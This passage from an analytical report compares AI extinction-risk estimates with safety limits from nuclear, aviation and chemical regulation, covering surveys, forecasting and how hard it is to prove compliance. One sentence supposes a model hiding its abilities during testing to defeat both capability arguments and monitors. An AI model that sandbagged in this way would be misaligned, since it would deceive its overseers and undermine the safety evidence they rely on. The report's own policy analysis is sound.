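| A person chosen at random dies | $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone dies with a probability of 1 in 8 billion | $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 | $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ |

An individual limit rules out only the death of the known person. A limit on expected deaths treats all three cases the same, and a steep F-N line restricts the small chance of extinction most.

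In *Equity in Risk Bearing*, Broome (1982) disputed Keeney's conclusion, arguing that utility functions of this type are incompatible with valuing fairness. As the table illustrates, killing a known person and killing someone chosen by lottery both cause one death, so any function of the number of deaths assigns them the same value, although most people would call the lottery fairer. If Broome is right, valuing fairness does not commit anyone to gambling on larger accidents.

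The dispute matters less for extinction than for a factory. Keeney assumed that people's risks were independent. According to *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, which extends his result to risks that rise and fall together, this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes equity in people's risks beforehand from equity in who dies. Extinction is perfectly equal by both standards, so spreading the risk more evenly cannot make it fairer. Lowering the probability of extinction reduces both expected deaths and the chance of catastrophe, so Lichtenstein's goals no longer compete.

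Individual and societal limits conflict when AI also saves lives. Suppose an AI system prevents 1,000 deaths a year, spread at random over the world, and creates an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that risk equals 80 expected deaths a year, so the system saves 920 lives a year on average and lowers everyone's risk of dying. A regulator who weights accidents by the square of their deaths would still forbid it, because the extinction risk would count 640 million times as much as the deaths prevented (calculated here).

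Rheinberger and Treich note that welfare rules sensitive to whether deaths happen together can violate the Pareto principle, under which a change that everybody prefers is an improvement. This is a strong argument against a slope of -2 if people care only about their own survival, but a weaker one if they also want their children or humanity to outlive them, since they might then refuse the AI system even though it makes them personally safer.

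### Do people mind deaths more when they come together?

Regulators and textbooks have often assumed that the public accepts more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. The NRC wrote in 1975 that this seemed to be the case. Engineers expressed it by weighting an accident that kills $N$ people as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. An F-N line with a slope of -2 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 2.

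In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that the evidence does not justify any such formula, partly because an accident also matters as a signal of what may follow. They asked several hundred students to choose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have prevented more deaths on average.

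Most later studies had similar results. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 sets of results, of which 13 show a preference for risking the larger accident, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse.

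Some studies found exceptions. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a reply to Keeney also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk for each member. One hundred chose the certain death, the option that rules out more than one death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. Twenty-two senior French officials in another study were strongly averse to catastrophes, as were respondents to a survey about nuclear power. The hazard and the respondent's job may therefore both affect how averse people are to catastrophes.

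Some of the evidence that people accept catastrophic risks reflects a preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin asked people to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks. This option is more catastrophic only in that it raises the variance in the number of deaths from 8.75 to 9 (calculated here), so hardly anyone can have chosen it for that reason. Participants' choices almost perfectly matched their judgments of which option was fairer.

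Wording also affects which risks people accept. When the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a choice about 600 threatened lives in terms of deaths, 78% of respondents preferred a gamble that might save everyone to letting 400 die for certain. When they described the same choice in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option.

Most of these surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and none involved a real decision. People may also respond less to each further death as the toll grows, an effect psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. Kent argued instead that each death in a larger toll matters at least as much as each death in a smaller one. He can reply that he was describing how a society should reason, and that numbing is a failure to do so.

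Taken at face value, however, the evidence would justify looser limits. Rheinberger's study of road accidents found an $\alpha$ of about 0.84. Applying that exponent to the British line above 1,000 deaths would raise its limit on extinction from $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ to about $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ (calculated here). The study covered accidents with a handful of deaths, so extending its exponent that far would be rash. Still, none of this evidence suggests that the public wants a slope as steep as the Dutch one.

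### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Surveys about a few hundred deaths can't show what people think of human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it for experiments. They presented three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third were taken to find extinction uniquely bad.

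The study had 1,251 British and 855 American participants, divided at random among five versions. Each percentage is the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
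| Survivors' descendants have a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the one for the sterility version among Americans. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the version with an excellent future. Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

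They conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions reduce the focus on victims, and the reminder draws attention to the long-term consequences. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which might mean that more people would agree on reflection. But the share who agreed rose from 23% to 50% after a few added sentences, so these answers are a poor basis for making a safety limit either stricter or looser.

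The majority's answer does put a bound on how much the lost future could lower the limit. Suppose every death counts equally, and let $F$ be the value of humanity's lost future, measured in lives. With 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion. Going on to extinction kills another 1.6 billion and loses the future, so that step is worse only if

$$1.6 \text{ billion} + F > 6.4 \text{ billion}$$

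or if $F$ is above 4.8 billion. Someone who answers with the majority therefore counts extinction as at most 12.8 billion deaths, which would lower the expected-deaths limit by a factor of no more than 1.6. For someone in the minority, the factor could be 2 or 10 million.

The same test shows a weakness in using a steep line to express the special badness of extinction. If the harm from $n$ deaths is $n^{2}$, killing 80% of people does 64% of the harm of killing everyone, so going from 80% to extinction adds less harm than going from no deaths to 80%. It would add more only if the exponent exceeded about 3.1 (both results calculated here). A person who accepts the Dutch slope, and adds nothing for the lost future, should therefore agree with the majority that extinction is not uniquely bad.

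Newer surveys suggest that people do think about the future when they consider extinction by itself. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

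In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, few participants scaled their concern to the number of deaths. The median participant said extinction would need a 20% probability this century to become society's highest priority. Participants who had first considered the same question for a city of one million people gave a median of 9.5%. Someone who went by expected deaths would require a probability 8,000 times lower for the whole world than for the city. Even if they required certainty that the city would be destroyed, their figure for extinction would be about 0.01% (calculated here). A highest priority is a much more demanding standard than a tolerable limit, so these percentages are not limits on AI. They do suggest that the expected-deaths reading is further from ordinary intuition than its simple arithmetic makes it seem.

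### Counting future people

If extinction also costs $F$ future lives, the expected-deaths limit becomes stricter by a factor of

$$\frac{N + F}{N}$$

Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that at least $10^{16}$ people could still live. With that estimate, the factor is about 1.25 million, and the British line's result falls from $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ to about $10^{-18}$ a year (calculated here). Kent uses a larger count, and his own limit becomes $10^{-22}$. The individual reading does not change, because it limits only each existing person's risk of death.

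The argument for including future people is that they would presumably value their lives as much as people do now, and that the loss of those lives distinguishes extinction from a catastrophe with survivors. This argument usually assumes that adding a happy person makes the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether it does, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. People who reject the assumption can hold that extinction wrongs only those it kills. Coleman and colleagues note that, under some ethical theories, extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering.

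It is also unclear whether future lives would be good. The version of the experiment with an excellent future had the largest effect, and in another of the studies, participants who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse. A regulator who multiplies by $10^{16}$ lives assumes that those lives would be worth living on the whole, which accident statistics cannot confirm.

No F-N line counts the descendants that people killed in a chemical explosion might have had, so critics can object that it is inconsistent to count future generations in the toll of extinction. The best reply is that an ordinary accident hardly changes how many people live in later centuries, because the survivors go on having children, whereas extinction reduces that number to zero.

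With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion would save 10 million lives on average (calculated here), more than most safety rules could ever save. A government that accepted this would have to neglect nearly every other danger, a further difficulty that is close to Shulman and Thornley's objection. One can accept that conclusion on ethical grounds and still doubt that a regulator has the authority to act on it.

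If AI would also prevent extinction from other causes, counting future generations does not change whether it reduces the expected loss of life. Suppose it adds a probability $p$ of extinction and removes a probability $q$ of extinction from pandemics or nuclear war. Both are multiplied by the same number of lives, so AI reduces the expected loss whenever $q$ is larger than $p$. Counting future generations therefore makes the limit much stricter for an AI system whose benefits are money or convenience, but not for one that makes human survival more likely overall.

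## The derived limits beside current estimates of AI risk

In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% to 10%. Spread over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times HSE's limit for the public and 1,000 times the American nuclear objective for accidental death. The estimates are little more than informed guesses, but many of the gaps are too wide for even a large error to close.

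### What experts estimate

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts. One question asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no time limit, but the median was also 5% for a version about the next 100 years, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

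AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

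Some laboratory staff gave higher figures in September 2026. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is for extinction alone. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared the odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

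Others warned of the danger without giving their own number. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

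Experienced forecasters give lower estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%.

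The fact that so many people say 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may be repeating what others have written. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had already written.

People's estimates can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people at a Harvard talk how likely extinction would be if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% about an hour later.

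### Yearly rates

To compare these estimates with the limits, one has to convert them to yearly rates. If the risk is the same every year, a probability $q$ over $T$ years corresponds to

$$p = 1 - (1 - q)^{1/T}$$

The last column was calculated here.

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 median | extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 100 years | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
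| AI researchers, 2024 median | extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 100 years (assumed) | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| AI experts in the tournament | extinction | 3% | 78 years | $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Superforecasters | extinction | 0.38% | 78 years | $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Hubinger | extinction | over 10% | 10 years | over 1% |

Russell skips this step. Doing the same with the 2023 survey would make its risk estimate look about a hundred times further above a yearly limit than it is.

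The yearly rate depends on the period as well as the probability. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's period as "this decade" instead of the next ten years. If that meant by the end of 2030, the yearly rate would be about 2.4%, more than twice the rate over ten years (calculated here).

Spreading the risk evenly over a century is also only a convention. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median estimate for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. If most of the risk comes after that, this year's risk is well below the average, and AI might meet a yearly limit now but exceed it later. If the whole 5% fell within ten years, the annual risk in those years would be about 0.5%, ten times the figure in the table (this report's calculation).

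The two surveys also count disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. If only a tenth of the outcomes the researchers had in mind would kill everyone, the 2023 rate for extinction would fall to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, about the same as the superforecasters' figure.

### How far the estimates exceed the limits

The table shows the ratio of each estimate to each limit, or "within" where the estimate does not exceed the limit. The rates are rounded, and the last column is for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million a year. All the ratios are this report's own calculations.

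| Limit on extinction | Hubinger, 1% | 2023 survey, $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | Superforecasters, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Sceptic, $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the air all year, all failures, $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11 | within | within | within |
| HSE's limit for the public, $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 5 | within | within |
| ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths, $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | within |
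| Cost-benefit analysis, $1 trillion a year, $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,100 | 57 | 6 | within |
| NRC's objective for accidental death, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| EPA's 1 in a million per lifetime, $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 700,000 | 35,000 | 3,500 | 70 |
| Bottom of Hong Kong's cut-off, $10^{-9}$ | 10 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| British F-N line, $1.25 \times 10^{-12}$ | $8 \times 10^{9}$ | $4 \times 10^{8}$ | $4 \times 10^{7}$ | 800,000 |
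| Dutch F-N line, $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ |

If the 2023 median is accepted as a rate of extinction, it exceeds every limit in the table except the first row's, which describes a passenger who never lands. Someone who accepts that rate therefore doesn't need to choose between the other rules. Under HSE's framework, AI would normally have to change or stop. The same is true at Hubinger's rate, which exceeds even the first row's limit and is ten times what HSE tolerates for workers.

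The survey's rate is only five times HSE's limit, though. It would meet the limit if the researchers had overestimated the risk fivefold, or if no more than a fifth of the outcomes they feared were extinction. At the superforecasters' rate, AI would be within HSE's limit for the public but at five times ONR's limit for accidents that kill at least 100 people. The risk would still have to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

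The best argument against this conclusion is that AI could bring large benefits. By the break-even formula, a yearly risk of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ is worth taking if AI brings the world about $57 trillion a year, nearly twice the output of the American economy (calculated here). Jones's model of 10% yearly growth puts the limit at 1.7% a year, which would allow even Hubinger's 1%. So a reader who rejects fixed limits and expects AI to make everybody much richer can accept the experts' risk estimates and still want AI development to continue.

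### If the risk is one in a million

The choice of rule matters a great deal for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million a year. That risk equals HSE's broadly acceptable level and is a tenth of ONR's limit for large accidents. A benefit of about $114 billion a year would justify the risk (calculated here). But it is twice the American nuclear objective, 70 times the stricter cancer benchmark, and far above both F-N lines. The sceptic could reasonably conclude either that AI needs no further safety measures or that its risk is intolerable, depending on which industry she thinks AI resembles.

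The Dutch line doesn't help settle disputes about how dangerous AI is, because AI would exceed it on even very low estimates of the risk. An annual extinction probability of one in a trillion would be 64 billion times the limit (calculated here).

A reader might arrive at one in a million from an argument like that of the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who gives no probability but calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery only under human direction, which is far from a self-sustaining process. He compares this to biology, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot assemble a living cell. His argument is about runaway self-improvement, so it gives much less reassurance about a terrorist using AI to design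 a pathogen, which would not require a self-improving system.

It is also hard to keep an estimate at one in a million a year without being very sure of it, because a small chance that the risk is much higher raises the mean. If the sceptic gives a 1% chance that the 2023 survey is right, her overall estimate rises to about 6 in a million a year, which is 12 times the NRC's objective. Five-sixths of that estimate comes from the survey (calculated here).

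### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such numbers. They see three ways to justify a probability to somebody who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction from AI. Insurers count past accidents, but no class of past events resembles extinction from AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, but in the tournament the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

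A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and a second who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably confident that the first would outscore the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This is a serious problem for comparisons with safety limits, because the NRC's objective allows a total of only 0.005% over a century (calculated here), which is far too low for anyone to judge a forecaster's accuracy from a track record.

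They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They object on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

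AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey and attributes its poor reputation to misunderstandings and an earlier write-up that was too brief. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against bias, but people within each group who worry about extinction may still have been more willing to answer.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this objection. They accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but think that whoever wants to restrict others must justify doing so.

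The disagreement is therefore largely about who has the burden of proof. In aviation and nuclear power, the company that wants to build or operate the machine has it, and a manufacturer who said that nobody could estimate the machine's failure rate would not get a certificate. But the NRC refused to use its own objectives as licensing standards partly because risk estimates were too uncertain, so a regulator can share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts and still insist on safeguards.

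Comparing the estimates with the limits also requires less precision than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The lower quartile of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament was 0.25% by 2100, or about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, which is still 64 times the NRC's objective (calculated here). Narayanan and Kapoor remark that they would call someone a techno-optimist only if her estimate were about a thousand times lower than 15%. If that means 0.015% over a century, it is 1.5 in a million a year, three times the objective (calculated here). Their objection is stronger against HSE's limit, where a fivefold error is enough to change the answer.

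### Could a developer show that it complies?

The simplest demonstration would be to run the system and wait. If the yearly probability of failure is $p$, the chance of getting through $T$ years without one is $e^{-pT}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, that chance must be 5% or less, so

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For the NRC's objective, this is 6 million years, more than twice as long as the genus *Homo* has existed. For HSE's limit, it is 30,000 years, and for the British F-N line, it is 2.4 trillion years (calculated here).

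Aircraft makers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, but the world's airlines together fly that much in about 35 years (calculated here). The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody could establish such a rate for a program by testing it before use. They also showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for ten years without failing, should expect only an even chance that it will run for another ten.

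Testing a fleet of systems in parallel cannot shorten the time needed to measure the probability of extinction, because there is only one world to test in and nobody would be left to record a failure. A developer therefore has to rely on an argument that its system is safe, and that argument may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

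$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. A safety report can estimate only $P(X|A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. In their example, a report puts this at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

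This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. The argument by Dar and colleagues that the RHIC collider was safe has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in each would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that we could not have observed anything else.

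The formula also shows how reliable a safety argument for AI would have to be. Suppose that a sound argument would rule out extinction completely, and that behind a flawed one the risk is the 2023 survey's $5 \times 10^{-4}$ a year. To meet the NRC's objective, the chance of a flaw can be at most

$$P(\neg A) \le \frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{5 \times 10^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

For any other limit, the allowed chance of a flaw is one divided by the gap in the survey's column. HSE's limit allows a 1 in 5 chance and ONR's limit for large accidents 1 in 50, but the British F-N line allows only 1 in 400 million (all calculated here). If even careful scientific papers contain serious errors at least one time in a thousand, a single argument could at best support a limit around the NRC's. A much lower limit may correctly state what people should tolerate, but a developer could not show that it had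 met that limit.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives a tiny probability, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that it understates the risk than that it overstates it. They also argue that several independent arguments can together be good enough, because one may hold if another fails. A later study of black holes at CERN's collider used three such arguments. It argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and that any that did neither would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

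Two independent safety arguments for AI, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed. That would support a limit of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ (calculated here). Making the arguments independent is hard, because a model that hid its abilities during testing could defeat both an argument that it lacks dangerous skills and an argument that its monitors would catch it.

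Safety cases for AI are still some way from this standard. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and British nuclear operators have had to write them since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it before release. Aircraft engineers base theirs on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests. Arguing from clean tests alone amounts to relying on failure-free testing, but for a few months instead of 6 million years.

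### Numerical limits in company frameworks and law

As of late 2026, no major developer, law or code appears to have set a maximum probability of extinction or mass death from AI. The most detailed evidence about companies comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve stated a tolerance that combined the probability of harm with its severity, and none documented how it had decided what to tolerate.

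Some companies have defined the harm without the probability:

| Company | Harm the framework describes | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse | none stated |
| OpenAI | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | none stated |
| Meta | a list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk | none stated |
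| Google DeepMind | "heightened risk of severe harm", undefined | none stated |

xAI's figure doesn't cover loss of control, and Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because its thresholds for them were "exploratory". OpenAI does use a number for AI that speeds up AI research, a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, but that is a limit on capability. Several frameworks also consider only marginal risk.

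The review dates from December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has begun to rewrite its own, so the details may have changed. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warned that relying on capability thresholds instead makes safeguards harder to justify, because they are not linked to a concrete accident.

The law mostly relies on the companies' own documents. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets certain risk management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Neither law sets a maximum probability of extinction. A company that has never stated a tolerable probability therefore can't violate one, and Stelling and colleagues add that it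 is unclear what would count as a violation.

A regulator could take the missing annual probabilities from existing rules. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths is almost the same as ONR's category of accidents that kill 100 people or more, for which the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of casualties. If that is counted as 1,000 deaths, the British F-N line would allow at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and the line for American dams at most 1 in a million. These figures require no extrapolation, because the rules already cover accidents of that size.
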